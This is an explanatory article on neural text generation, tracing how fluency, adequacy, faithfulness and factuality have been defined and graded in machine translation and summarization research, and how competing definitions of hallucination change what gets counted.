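# Fluency and faithfulness in neural text generation, and why better fluency made hallucination more visible

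## How neural systems write text, and what they are given to work from

Neural text generation is the use of neural networks to write text. It includes machine translation, summarizing documents, describing data, answering questions, and writing stories or conversation with no fixed content. Since the mid-2010s, such systems have produced increasingly grammatical and natural sentences, a quality researchers call fluency. Keeping to the facts has proved harder. A translation may contain things the original never mentioned, a summary may change what the article said, and an answer may describe events that never happened. Such content is usually called hallucination.

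For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a neural system on translations of the Koran and gave it the German sentence *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). The system produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is correct English but useless as a translation.

### One token at a time

A neural generator writes from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network takes in the source, which is the sentence, document or table that the output should convey, and the tokens it has already produced. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure picks a token and adds it to the output, and the network runs again. Writing stops when the procedure picks a special end-of-sentence token.

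Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, set this out for translation in a form that is still standard. If x is the source and y₁, y₂, … yₜ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose a model is given the German sentence above and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Look" as the first word, 0.4 to "around" after "Look", 0.9 to "you" after "Look around", and 0.9 to stopping there. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.16.

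Their system used an encoder to turn the source sentence into a fixed list of numbers and a decoder to write the translation from that list. They describe the decoder as essentially a language model (a model of which words tend to follow which) conditioned on the source. Later systems added attention, which lets the decoder use a new weighted mix of the source words at every step. Many large language models now have no separate encoder and instead continue the text from a prompt that contains the source. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, still describe most approaches as estimating the probability of the next word.

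To train a translation or summarisation system, developers collect sources and pair each with a human-written output, called the reference text. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used 12 million English–French sentence pairs. Training then adjusts the network to make the reference texts as probable as possible given their sources, a method known as maximum likelihood. It does this by maximising the average of log p(y | x) over the training pairs, where x is the source and y is the reference. Because p(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training therefore raises the probability the network gives to each reference token, given the source and the reference's earlier tokens.

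That objective does not separately measure whether the source supports a token. The source matters only to the extent that it makes the reference easier to predict. Training also differs from use, which *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) raises as a possible problem. During training, the decoder predicts each word using the preceding words of the reference, but afterwards it has to use the words it has produced itself.

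Reference texts are also used to score outputs. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts how many of the output's n-grams (runs of one, two, three or four words) also occur in the reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, was designed to count how many of the reference's n-grams occur in the output. Neither measure compares the output with the source. If the reference is "Look around you", the wrong translation "Look behind you" matches two words out of three, while the passable "Have a glance about" matches none. Becker and colleagues found BLEU in 69 of the papers they reviewed and ROUGE in 46, more than any other automatic measures, and they warn that both often agree poorly with human judgement.

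### Picking the words

The trained network supplies probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into text. The obvious aim is to find the most probable output overall, but there are too many possible sequences to compare, so a common shortcut is beam search. It keeps a small number of partial outputs, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable few before the next step.

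A narrow beam provides most of the improvement in translation quality. Sutskever and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks that scored 33.0 BLEU (on a scale of 100) when it kept one partial translation, 34.5 when it kept two, and 34.8 with twelve. Too wide a beam can make translations worse. When Koehn and Knowles varied the width across eight language pairs, quality peaked at widths between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian) and then mostly fell, chiefly because the translations became too short. So even in translation, the output that the model scores highest is not reliably the best.

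Beam search fails much more badly on stories and other open-ended continuations. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the language model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, the continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attribute this to the vocabulary's long tail of tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together have enough probability that a random draw lands on one fairly often.

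Practical sampling methods therefore cut off or shrink the tail of unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so the set is small when the next word is nearly certain and large when many words are plausible. A third method, lowering the "temperature", shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones before the draw. All three methods affect which of the model's candidate tokens are selected, but none compares the candidates with the source.

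### Systems with less room to add

Before about 2016, the dominant translation systems were phrase-based rather than neural. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) describe a standard version in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*. It starts from a large table of phrase pairs, built by counting how often a run of foreign words lines up with a run of English ones in existing translations. A "phrase" here is any short run of words, so German *es gibt* can be paired with "there is". From 320,000 sentence pairs, they collected about 3.2 million different phrase pairs of up to four words.

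To translate, the system cuts the source sentence into phrases, swaps each for an English entry from the table, and reorders the results where that helps. It looks for the English sentence e that maximises, for a foreign sentence f,

p(f | e) × p(e)

with an extra factor to adjust for length. The first term comes from the phrase table and the reordering model, and measures how well the English corresponds to the foreign sentence. The second comes from a separate language model, and measures how plausible e is as English. A neural system has one network and one probability for both jobs, and no component in it is responsible for correspondence alone.

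The phrase-based system also keeps a tally of which source words it has translated. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a four-word source sentence. The tally starts at 0, 0, 0, 0. Translating the second and third words together changes it to 0, 1, 1, 0, and those two words cannot be translated again. The sentence is finished only when the tally reaches 1, 1, 1, 1. The ordinary neural systems of the time had no tally and stopped whenever they produced the end-of-sentence token, so they could skip a word or translate it twice. In one Chinese sentence about airports, the neural system translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "be forced to". Tu and colleagues reduced such errors by feeding a running record of past attention back into the network, but this record only influences the decoder's choices and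 does not rule any out.

The tally offers limited protection because it guarantees that some table entry accounted for each word, but not that the entry was a good one. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based system with equal BLEU scores on German news. They estimated that the neural system had dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words (5.9 per cent) and the phrase-based one 2,274 (3.5 per cent). Larger models also omit words. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the comparison with Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, after fine-tuning it for translation. The fine-tuned model dropped fewer of the common words than a conventional neural system did, but it dropped 13.5 per cent of very rare words, compared with 8.7 per cent for the conventional system.

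The difference is sharper when a word is not in a phrase-based system's table. The system typically copies the word into the output unchanged. The German verb *einkesselte*, which in context means "closed in on", was new to both systems in the news comparison. The phrase-based system wrote "police einkesselte him", while the neural system, which had split the verb into four fragments, wrote "police stabbed him". The neural system handled unseen words better on average, getting 60.1 per cent right against the phrase-based system's 53.2, but the two made different kinds of error. A phrase-based system built from medical texts turned "Look around you" into "Schaue by dich around", which no one would take for a finished translation. Some phrase-based errors were passable English, such as "And you see.", produced by the system built from the Koran.

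Templates leave even less room for invention. A program with the pattern "Rain in [place] on [day]" fills the slots from a weather table, so it can go wrong only if the table or the pattern is wrong. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the text from template systems as usually reliable, but stiff and limited in wording.

An extractive summariser selects passages from the document and joins them, while an abstractive one writes new sentences token by token, like a neural translator. Extracts can mislead, for instance when "she denied it" ends up next to a sentence about another woman, but every word in them comes from the document. An abstractive summariser can write any word in its vocabulary. Some systems combine the two approaches, choosing at each step whether to copy a word from the document or generate one. Much of the training data for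 summarisation comes from news sites, where headlines and opening sentences serve as reference summaries. One widely used collection, XSum, pairs each of 227,000 BBC articles with a one-sentence summary.

### With a source and without one

Every example so far, except the one about unicorns, has involved a source. Holtzman and colleagues call such tasks directed generation, since the output is a constrained transformation of the input, and contrast them with open-ended generation, where many different continuations would be acceptable. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction, based on whether the input contains the information the output needs. In translation the input contains exactly that information, while in summarisation it contains more, so the system has to leave some out. A story prompt contains much less, and the system is meant to invent the rest.

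Data-to-text generation, which turns tables or records into prose, also has a source. One example from Li and colleagues is a short table about Frank Lino that gives his date of birth, his birthplace in Brooklyn and the caption of an FBI surveillance photo. The generated sentence gets the date and the borough right but describes him as a criminal defence attorney. A reader with the table can see that it lists no occupation.

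The line is not perfectly sharp, and conversation can fall on either side of it, depending on whether the system has a document to work from. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) treats the difference as one of degree, and its experiments gave the system only a set percentage of each source sentence. At zero per cent, every source is the same empty string, so beam search returns the same sentence every time.

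Question answering takes two forms. In one, the system receives passages along with the question, either supplied directly or found by a search step and added to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Those passages are a source in the full sense. In the other form, the system receives only the question and has to answer from what it知 stored in its parameters during training. Becker and colleagues call the passages external knowledge and what the parameters hold internal knowledge. Answering from internal knowledge resembles open-ended generation, such as writing a story, in having no source, but the question still has a right answer.

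A single chatbot now does all of these jobs, so whether it has a source to work from depends on the request, not the model. A user who asks when American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine supplies no source unless they also paste in a text such as a news article.

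## Fluency, adequacy, faithfulness and factuality

A user who asks a chatbot to summarize a pasted news article can judge the summary in four ways, which require different evidence. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text is, and anyone who knows the language can judge it from the output alone. Adequacy, a term from translation, is how much of the source's meaning the output preserves, so judging it requires reading both texts. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything the output states, which also requires reading both. Factuality is whether those statements are true, and checking it requires more than the source because the source may be wrong.

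The generated sentence calling Frank Lino a criminal defence attorney can be identified as unfaithful from the source table alone, but finding out whether he ever practised law requires another record. A fifth notion, believability, is how likely the output seems to match the source when readers cannot check the source themselves.

### One source, eight outputs

A source sentence might read, "Canberra, the capital of Australia, lies on the coast." Canberra is the capital, but it is well inland. Because the sentence contains both a true claim and a false one, an output based on it can be fluent or not, faithful or not, and true or not, in any combination.

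| Output | Fluent | Faithful | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | yes | yes | yes |
| Canberra, the Australian capital, is a coastal city. | yes | yes | no |
| Canberra, the capital of Australia, is smaller than Sydney. | yes | no | yes |
| Canberra is the largest city in Australia. | yes | no | no |
| Canberra are capital of the Australia. | no | yes | yes |
| Canberra on coast lie. | no | yes | no |
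| Canberra more small than Sydney are. | no | no | yes |
| Canberra most large city in Australia are. | no | no | no |

The description of the city as coastal is false but faithful, because it repeats an error in the source. A translation system that produced it would have translated correctly. The comparison with Sydney is true, but nothing in the source supports it, so someone checking it would need to look elsewhere to confirm it.

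An output could also correct an error in the source. "Canberra lies inland" is fluent and true, but it contradicts the sentence it is supposed to convey. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A translator working on a witness statement has to keep the witness's mistakes, while a chatbot answering a geography question should not repeat errors from its source.

The sentences in the disfluent rows are only mildly garbled, so a reader can still tell what they mean. A badly scrambled sentence, such as "Coast capital the of lies on", makes no definite statement, so a judge has nothing to compare with the source or the world. Fluency and faithfulness are separate, but a judge can assess faithfulness only when the text is at least minimally fluent.

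### Omissions and additions

The first output in the table omits half of the source. It is faithful because the source supports what remains, but it is not a fully adequate translation. Omissions reduce adequacy, but only additions and distortions reduce faithfulness. Taken literally, these definitions make an empty output perfectly faithful and completely inadequate. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so it should not be expected to be fully adequate, but a reader can still expect it to be faithful.

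Translation researchers often use "adequacy" broadly enough to cover additions as well. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, count omitted phrases, reversed relationships, changed names and unsupported information as errors that a fluent translation can contain. In this broad sense, a fully adequate translation is also faithful. The scales people have used to grade translations are narrower. They mostly measure how much of the original survives, and some don't penalize invented content.

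### Sixty years of grading translations

Scoring translations on two scales goes back at least to *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), part of a report by ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on machine translation. John B. Carroll, who ran the experiment, used three human and three machine translations of a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*. He reasoned that a translation's two major characteristics were its intelligibility and its fidelity to the original, and that a translation could have one without the other.

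Raters first scored the intelligibility of each translated sentence from 1 to 9 without seeing the original. They then read the original and scored how much information it added to what they had learned from the translation. A higher second score meant lower fidelity. Half of the 36 raters could read Russian. The other half were Harvard undergraduates who could not, so they read a carefully prepared English translation instead.

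The fidelity scale ran from 0 to 9. A 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning the rater had taken from the translation, so distortion was the worst possible failing. A 0 meant that the original contained less information than the translation. The description of that score assumed that the translator had added something to help the reader, so addition apparently didn't count as a failing.

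The machine translations averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 for intelligibility, and the human ones between 7.4 and 8.3. The fidelity scores separated the six translations in the same way and to the same extent, and the two ratings gave different information about only a few sentences. The method made this partly inevitable, because a rater who couldn't make sense of a translated sentence would learn a great deal from the original, so the sentence would score badly for fidelity too, however accurate its individual word choices were.

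The terms "fluency" and "adequacy" became standard through machine translation evaluations in the early 1990s for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the systems' output for errors, which was slow and expensive. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested a replacement with nine raters who did not know the source languages. These raters took about 11 minutes per passage to judge adequacy on a five-point scale and 4 minutes to judge fluency, while the professional panel took 26 minutes. The nine raters' scores also distinguished the systems more sharply.

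White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, describe the method that resulted. For fluency, raters decided whether each sentence read like good English, without consulting a correct version. For adequacy, the organisers cut a professional translation of the same text into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and raters judged how far the information in each fragment appeared in the machine's output. A passage's adequacy was the average over its fragments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

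adequacy = [sum of (rating − 1) / (5 − 1)] / number of fragments

A passage with four fragments rated 5, 5, 3 and 1 would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63. If the system had also invented a sentence about a lawsuit, the score would still be 0.63, because the raters scored only fragments of the professional translation, and none of those matches the invented sentence. The measure detects omissions and distortions but not pure additions, which a test of faithfulness has to catch.

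Since 2006, the main venue for such grading has been WMT, an annual workshop (now a conference) where research groups run their systems on the same test texts. WMT began with two five-point scales developed by the Linguistic Data Consortium. The fluency scale ran from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English". The adequacy scale measured how much of the meaning of a human reference translation the output expressed, from "none" to "all". It had the same gap as DARPA's, because a translation that conveyed everything in the reference and then added a falsehood still met the description of a 5.

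### Why the two scores rise and fall together

WMT's organisers soon began to doubt that they needed both scales. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that two judges gave the same translation an identical fluency score only 40 per cent of the time and an identical adequacy score 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. They also ranked the competing systems by each score. Across twelve combinations of test set and language direction, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.71 and 1.00, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. They suggested that people have a hard time separating fluency from adequacy and that "the distinction might be false".

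The numbers don't establish that much, because each correlation compares the average scores of five to eight systems, not the scores of individual sentences, and a well-built system will tend to do better on both scales. One weak entry, from Saarland University, came last on both in nine of the ten comparisons it entered. Judges also scored fluency and adequacy in the same batches, with the source and the reference translation on the screen, which made it hard to keep the two judgements separate.

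Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, report that the 2007 correlation led other evaluators to merge the fluency and adequacy scales into one. They argued for separating the scales again and had online workers rate each in a separate job, scoring one translation at a time on a 100-point slider. In the fluency job, workers saw neither the source nor a reference. The two scores still agreed closely. Calculated from the published averages, the rank correlation is about 0.92 for twelve Spanish-to-English systems and 0.88 for eleven English-to-Spanish ones. There were exceptions, such as a Spanish-to-English system that beat a rival on fluency but had significantly lower adequacy.

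To weed out careless workers, Graham and colleagues included deliberately damaged translations and checked whether the scores dropped. They repeated two of the words elsewhere in the sentence when testing fluency judgments, and deleted a phrase when testing adequacy judgments. Only 94 of the 319 people who judged adequacy for Spanish-to-English passed this consistency test. The test included no translations with invented content, so a worker who noticed missing content but never penalised additions could still pass.

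WMT abandoned both scales after 2007. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, attribute this to low agreement between judges. From 2008 to 2016, WMT based its official results on people's rankings of translations against each other. In 2016 the organisers also tried the slider method, which slides from WMT (2016) describe as a judgement of adequacy, with fluency as an optional tiebreaker. According to Martindale and Carpuat, the pilot's results correlated so well with the rankings that WMT made adequacy alone its official measure in 2017. Losing a separate fluency score matters less because fluency and adequacy are closely related, but they don't give this as the reason for the change.

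Fluency and adequacy scores may be related not only because good systems are good at both, but also because a clumsy translation really conveys less. Martindale and Carpuat showed people a translation that earlier graders had rated higher for adequacy than for fluency, and asked a simple question about its meaning. Half of the participants who had answered every other question correctly got this one wrong. It would be fair to mark such a sentence down for adequacy, since its readers don't receive the meaning.

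More troubling, fluency may influence adequacy scores. A grader may read a smooth sentence and assume that the content is right, or read an awkward one and mark it down for meaning as well as style. White and colleagues faced a similar problem when their raters judged the same passages for comprehension, fluency and adequacy. Raters might remember giving a text good marks in one task and repeat them in the next. From August 1994, White and colleagues gave raters different texts in each task to prevent these "halo effects". They do not estimate how large the effects had been.

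Later evidence suggests that fluency affects adequacy judgements only partly, if at all, at least among professionals. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professionals to choose between human and machine translations of Chinese news. Translators judged adequacy, and native English revisers judged fluency. On isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine version 49.5 per cent of the time and the human version 41.4 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The revisers chose the machine version only 31.7 per cent of the time and significantly preferred the human one. If adequacy judgements simply followed fluency, the translators should have preferred the human versions too.

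That result may not carry over to less skilled graders. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores for both qualities than professional translators did. The result also depended on how much text the judges saw. When they saw whole articles, the adequacy judges preferred the human translation by 52 per cent to 37.

For the study of hallucination, sentences whose fluency and adequacy scores diverge matter more than the averages. Among 43,911 translated segments submitted to WMT in 2016, Martindale and Carpuat counted 434, or about 1 per cent, that were fluent but inadequate. So few cases barely change a system's average, so the two scores can correlate almost perfectly across systems even when some individual translations are fluent but wrong. Among different translations of one sentence, the more fluent ones may even be less accurate.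 If fluency does inflate adequacy scores, the 1 per cent is probably an underestimate, because graders would have rated some inadequate translations as adequate.

### Grading a translation without its source

In much of this history, the people grading adequacy never consulted the source. Carroll's undergraduates, DARPA's raters and Graham and colleagues' online workers all compared the output with another translation in their own language. Graham and colleagues defend this practice by assuming that the reference accurately captures the source's meaning, so graders don't need the source. They add that graders who know only one language are much easier to find. The 1966 experiment offers some support, since the scores from raters who could read Russian did not further distinguish the six translations.

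Gain and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that adequacy by definition relates an output to its source, and that a reference is only one person's rendering of that source. Matching the reference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good translation. On this view, evaluators who work without the source measure agreement between two texts in the target language.

Gain and colleagues' main example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." Without more context, the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. Suppose the person who writes the reference translation decides that it is Mohan's. A system that correctly keeps the ambiguity may then lose marks for differing from the reference, while one that also chooses Mohan scores well despite adding information that the source does not contain. That translation is unfaithful even if the rejected proposal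 was in fact Mohan's. Gain and colleagues hold that a faithful translation should preserve the ambiguity where the target language can express it naturally.

The target language's grammar sometimes forces a translator to add details that the source doesn't give. English "my friend has arrived" doesn't indicate the friend's sex, but the usual French translations are *mon ami est arrivé* for a man and *mon amie est arrivée* for a woman. Gain and colleagues count such alternatives as equally compatible with the source. A grader who has only the reference translation sees one of them and may wrongly mark the other as an error. A strict definition of faithfulness, under which the source must support every detail of the output, also needs an exception for these details.

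The same problem affects automatic measures, including some that receive the source. COMET is a neural network that predicts a quality score from the source, the output and a reference. Gain and colleagues tested how much it relies on the source and on the reference by taking 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replacing one or the other with an unrelated sentence. COMET's average score for the original sets was 0.88. Replacing the source lowered it only to 0.84, even though the output was no longer a translation of the source. Replacing the reference left the translation correct but lowered the score to 0.45, a drop 10.43 times as large.

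The ratio was most extreme for COMET. It was 1.5 for XCOMET-XXL, a related measure, and 1.34 overall for MetricX-24. Nearly all of MetricX-24's imbalance came from translations into English. In translations out of English, the two replacements had about the same effect.

This is good evidence that COMET gives far more weight to the reference, but the test is crude. An unrelated sentence is a much bigger change than a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, so the ratios don't show how often these measures would miss a small invented detail. Gain and colleagues warn that a measure can react to a change in the source without understanding it.

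References are useful in practice because they often make automatic scores agree better with human ones. Gain and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, judged translation systems with 89.1 per cent accuracy when it had the reference, and 87.6 per cent when it had the source as well. They attribute this to a weakness of the model, which is better at comparing two texts in one language than texts across languages. Removing the source would raise the score, but the model would no longer check the translation against the source, as adequacy requires. Where the human graders also worked from a reference, some of the agreement comes from that shared method. As an alternative, they suggest having a language model judge the output against the source before it sees the reference, though they caution that this is not guaranteed to work.

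## What counts as a hallucination, and whether fluency is part of the definition

Graders who can see the source can agree that "Take heed of your own souls" is a bad translation of a sentence meaning "Look around you", but whether it is also a hallucination depends on their definition. Most definitions require the output to contain something the source does not support. They differ on how much of the output has to be wrong and whether it has to read well.

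### Definitions with and without fluency

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) describe hallucinations as translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source. In their example, a system trained on medical texts turned the German for "But be subtle about it" into a statement about drug behaviour in patients with kidney problems. To count hallucinations, one of them graded 100 sentences from each subject area without knowing which system had produced them. The grader rated each translation as adequate, partially adequate or inadequate, and rated its fluency on a similar three-point scale with the source hidden. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partially fluent but not adequate. Of the human translations mixed in as a check, 2 per cent met this definition.

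Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, automated a similar test, though they call what it finds "fluently inadequate" output. For an output h and a reference translation r, the conditions are

fluency(h) > τf and adequacy(h, r) < τa

where τf and τa are thresholds. The fluency score comes from a language model, and they set τf so that 90 per cent of human-written reference sentences would pass. To set τa, they paired reference translations with unrelated ones and chose a cut-off that would reject 99 per cent of the mismatched pairs. Because they compare the output with a reference, both lost and added meaning lower the adequacy score. They use the word "hallucinated" more narrowly, for information in the output that the reference lacks, and fluency plays no part in that measure.

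The fluency test is lenient. In a trial on WMT data, only 61 per cent of the translations that passed had been rated fluent by human graders. Martindale and colleagues tolerate a possible overestimate of fluency because they mainly wanted to compare systems.

By contrast, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support, "regardless of the quality of the summary". The researchers firmly told their annotators to judge hallucination separately from quality. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

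Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the broadest definition in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, where they include any generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful" to the source. "Nonsensical" covers text that nobody would call fluent, but in the same passage they describe hallucinated text as giving an impression of fluency.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) is also inconsistent about whether a hallucination must be fluent. It introduces hallucinations as fully or moderately fluent, then defines the ordinary kind as any severely inadequate translation, "fluent or otherwise". One of its two types is the oscillatory hallucination, which contains repetition. In one example, a German sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became a rambling one about what "the us" has been.

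A test adapted from Lee and colleagues (2018) does not measure fluency. It adds one word to the start of the source text and translates it again. If the original translation was passable (a BLEU score above 0.09, on a scale of 0 to 1) and the new one has almost nothing in common with it (below 0.01), the new one counts as a hallucination. This defines hallucination by the system's instability, so nobody can apply the test to a single translation.

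### Five outputs under five definitions

The outputs that Koehn and Knowles published show where the definitions differ. Besides the line about souls, they include "Sughum gravecorn", which a neural system trained on legal texts produced for the same German sentence, and a phrase-based system's half-translated "Schaue by dich around". Another output reads "police stabbed him", where the police had only closed in.

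Reiter, a researcher in computer-generated text, discussed an example of omission in a 2018 blog post. Systems in a contest had to describe a coffee shop called Cotto, near The Bakers. One wrote "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", which is true but doesn't say that Cotto is a coffee shop.

The table adds a fifth definition. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) counts a translation as a hallucination only if it is completely or largely detached from the source.

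| Output | Not adequate, at least partly fluent | Fluency above one threshold, adequacy below another | Detached from the source | Any unsupported span | Nonsensical or unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take heed of your own souls. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sughum gravecorn. | no | no | unclear | arguably | yes |
| Schaue by dich around. | no | no | no | arguably | yes |
| police stabbed him | unclear | probably not | no | yes | yes |
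| Cotto is a place near The Bakers. | unclear | probably not | no | no | no |

All five definitions cover the line about souls. "Take heed" may be a distant echo of "look around", but the German mentions no souls.

"Sughum gravecorn" is at least as far from its source, yet the two definitions that require fluency exclude it. Guerreiro and colleagues' categories don't clearly cover it either, because they divide hallucinations into repetitive ones and largely fluent ones. Maynez and colleagues' definition covers it if taken literally, although an annotator could object that an invented word makes no claim that a source could support. Maynez and colleagues were writing about English summaries of English articles, where this problem rarely comes up.

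Almost nothing in the half-translated sentence is invented. Two of its words come straight from the source, "around" is right, and only "by" lacks a clear basis. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it is nonsense, which seems a poor reason to group it with the line about souls. Raunak and colleagues exclude translations that only copy the source.

The classifications nearly reverse for "police stabbed him". "Stabbed" is a hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition and Ji and colleagues' general one, because the source does not support it. Ji and colleagues add that most translation researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from its source. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude mistranslated names because they are failed attempts to translate part of the source, and the same reasoning excludes a mistranslated verb. Martindale and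 colleagues' test would probably rate the sentence adequate, since it shares two of its three words with the reference and they set the threshold using unrelated sentences.

Müller and colleagues describe hallucinations as "not adequate" in one place and "inadequate" in another, so it is unclear whether partially adequate translations count. A grader would probably call the sentence partially adequate. The stabbing counts as a hallucination if such translations do, and not otherwise. The same is true of the vague line about Cotto, if the definition extends to restaurant descriptions.

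Reiter's post defines hallucination as text that is untrue or at least not in the input data. The line about Cotto is an omission and doesn't fit that definition, but the post lists it as an example alongside two inventions, in which one system gave Cotto a low price range and another called it a pub. Lee and colleagues also counted some overly short translations as hallucinations. Most later definitions exclude omissions, with good reason, since a system that leaves information out needs a different remedy from one that invents it.

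The table also gives every "yes" the same weight. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes-or-no labels because some hallucinations do far more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably won't affect the patient's care.

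### How the definition changes the count

Suppose an older and a newer system each translate 100 sentences, and each gets 40 of them badly wrong. Ten of the older system's bad translations are fluent, compared with 30 of the newer one's. If hallucinations must be fluent, the count has tripled, from 10 to 30. If any severely inadequate translation qualifies, it is 40 for both. With fluency in the definition,

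hallucination rate = share of translations that are inadequate × share of those that are fluent

so the rate can rise while adequacy stays exactly the same. It can also fall if a developer makes the bad translations less grammatical, which no user would regard as progress.

Whether the definition requires fluency affects comparisons between old and new systems. On unfamiliar subjects, Müller and colleagues counted hallucinations in 4 per cent of a phrase-based system's translations and 35 per cent of a neural system's. More than half of the phrase-based system's translations were inadequate, but many of these were too garbled to count as hallucinations.

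There is still a case for requiring fluency. Koehn and Knowles worried about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text, and a fluent but false translation is more likely to mislead those readers than garbled output such as "Schaue by dich around". Counting only fluent errors measures that danger better than counting all errors, though it doesn't measure how closely a system keeps to its source.

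Guerreiro and colleagues had professional translators label 3,415 translations, chosen mainly because automatic detectors had flagged them as suspicious. The translators labeled 294 as hallucinations, 1,073 as having other errors, and 2,048 as correct. A version of COMET that works without a reference translation found the other errors about as well as the standard version did, but caught fewer than half as many hallucinations. This supports separating translations that are detached from the source from those with smaller mistakes. It gives little support for requiring hallucinations to be fluent, because 86 of the 294 were repetitive loops.

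Even if the definition of hallucination leaves out fluency, fluency still affects the count, because annotators cannot check text that is too garbled to understand. As output became more readable, some of what annotators once had to dismiss as gibberish would have become identifiable false statements. This effect should be much smaller than the one in the example above, and it disappears once nearly all output is readable.

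### From fluency to confidence

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language models are fluent by default, so fluency "draws no useful boundary" between hallucinations and other errors. The paper uses confidence instead, defining a hallucination as a wrong answer that does not explicitly express uncertainty. "I am not sure, but maybe 2021" would not count as a hallucination even if the date were wrong, because the reader can tell that it needs checking.

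Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said hallucination should be kept distinct from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Confidence in this sense is, like fluency, a matter of wording, and it affects hallucination counts in a similar way. If a model begins to hedge its wrong answers, its count will fall even though it gets no more answers right. Kim and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they want hedged errors reported separately.

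Parts of their procedure for labelling errors are harder to defend. If a model fails to answer a question correctly, they ask it again using paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, they label the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" despite knowing that it was Noah. If every attempt fails, they label the error a "confabulation", unless the model expresses doubt in at least one attempt, in which case they do not count it as a hallucination.

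These labels apply to the question rather than to any single answer, which leads to odd results. Suppose a model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly. Under the formal rule this is a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even though the model has stated nothing false. But a confident wrong answer does not count as a hallucination if the model answers one paraphrase with "I don't know" and none correctly, even though a user who asked only once would have seen no sign of doubt.

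### A word from image processing

In computer vision, "hallucination" originally described something useful. Ji and colleagues trace the term to Baker and Kanade's 1999 work, which added plausible detail to low-resolution pictures of faces, although Eric Mjolsness had used it in a 1986 doctoral thesis. Researchers also applied it to filling in missing parts of pictures and creating new pictures. Later, people working on image captioning and object detection began to use it for the error of reporting an object that is not in the picture.

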